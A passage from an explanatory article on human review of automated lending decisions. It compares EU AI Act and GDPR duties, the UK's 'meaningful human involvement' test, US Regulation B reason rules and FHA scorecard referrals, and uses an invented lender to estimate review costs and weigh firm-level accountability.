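A system already in use before December 2027 is subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A private lender could therefore keep using an old model for some time without having to meet them. If it retrains the model every year, it will need to know which changes count as significant.

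The same amendment requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, including that of reviewers. Previously, companies had to ensure that this understanding was sufficient. The amendment also lets companies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This could help a lender compare referral and reversal rates between groups for which it otherwise has no data.

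Some lending software may not count as AI. The act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, which is how experts described the traffic light in the HIIG study. The 2026 amendment complicates this boundary by including expert systems in its list of AI types. The GDPR and the credit directive avoid the problem because their rules apply to automated processing, whether or not it uses AI.

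### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK has moved in the direction the Commission proposed for the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies can now automate most of their significant decisions about people without first obtaining consent or showing that automation is necessary. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

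The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act does not list the reviewer's competence, information, time or authority as factors, but the government can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. An employee who signs every output would probably not be meaningfully involved. An employee who sees only a score probably wouldn't be either, because the decision would then result almost entirely from profiling.

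The invented lender could refuse its 2,000 high-risk applicants automatically with less legal difficulty in the UK than in the EU. It would still have to tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Schufa judgment does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

### Reasons and referrals in the United States

US federal law entitles refused borrowers to reasons but gives them no general right to a human reviewer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

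The official commentary on Regulation B covers low-confidence review directly. If a lender refuses an application because of its score, the reasons must come from the factors in the scoring system. If the score falls into a "gray band" and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment. Reviewers therefore have to record why they refused an applicant, even though the law does not require lenders to have reviewers.

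Applicants for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) get more protection. Lenders run most applications through the FHA's scorecard, TOTAL, which returns "Accept" or "Refer". If it returns "Refer", an underwriter must assess the application manually, and the lender may not refuse it solely because of the scorecard's result. Manual underwriting has its own limits on debt relative to income, so the underwriter cannot approve everyone who seems reliable.

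Here a model's output triggers human review. The scorecard has no automatic refusal, so "Refer" sends everyone it does not accept to a person, not just a middle band. That includes applicants with high-confidence but wrong scores.

That protection can be expensive. If the invented lender's 2,000 automatically refused applicants have an average default probability of 30%, reviewing them all would cost about $300 each, or $600,000, more than refusing them. Reviewing only the 100 who ask would cost about $30,000 on the same assumptions. The comparison leaves out the benefit to applicants who were wrongly refused, some of whom would never ask for a review.

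### Accountability at the level of the firm

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned whether a human in the loop is a good way to govern AI. They considered it more important to retain overall accountability, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

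There is a good case for holding the firm itself accountable. A firm that relies on its reviewers may blame them for mistakes they had neither the time nor the information to catch. An accountable firm would have to answer for all 10,000 decisions, including the 8,500 that no reviewer saw. It would also have a reason to drop reviews that make decisions worse, as human underwriting did at the US car lender, and to spend the money on better data or random checks.

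But a firm can be fully accountable to its supervisor without correcting one applicant's refusal. A supervisor mainly looks at losses and patterns across many loans, where a single missing severance payment does not show up. The applicant needs someone who can look at the evidence and change the result.

The EU's GDPR makes the company responsible for showing that it complies with data protection principles, and separately gives people a right to human intervention. A lender could make a senior manager responsible for the model's overall performance and still give every refused applicant access to a reviewer who can ask for documents.
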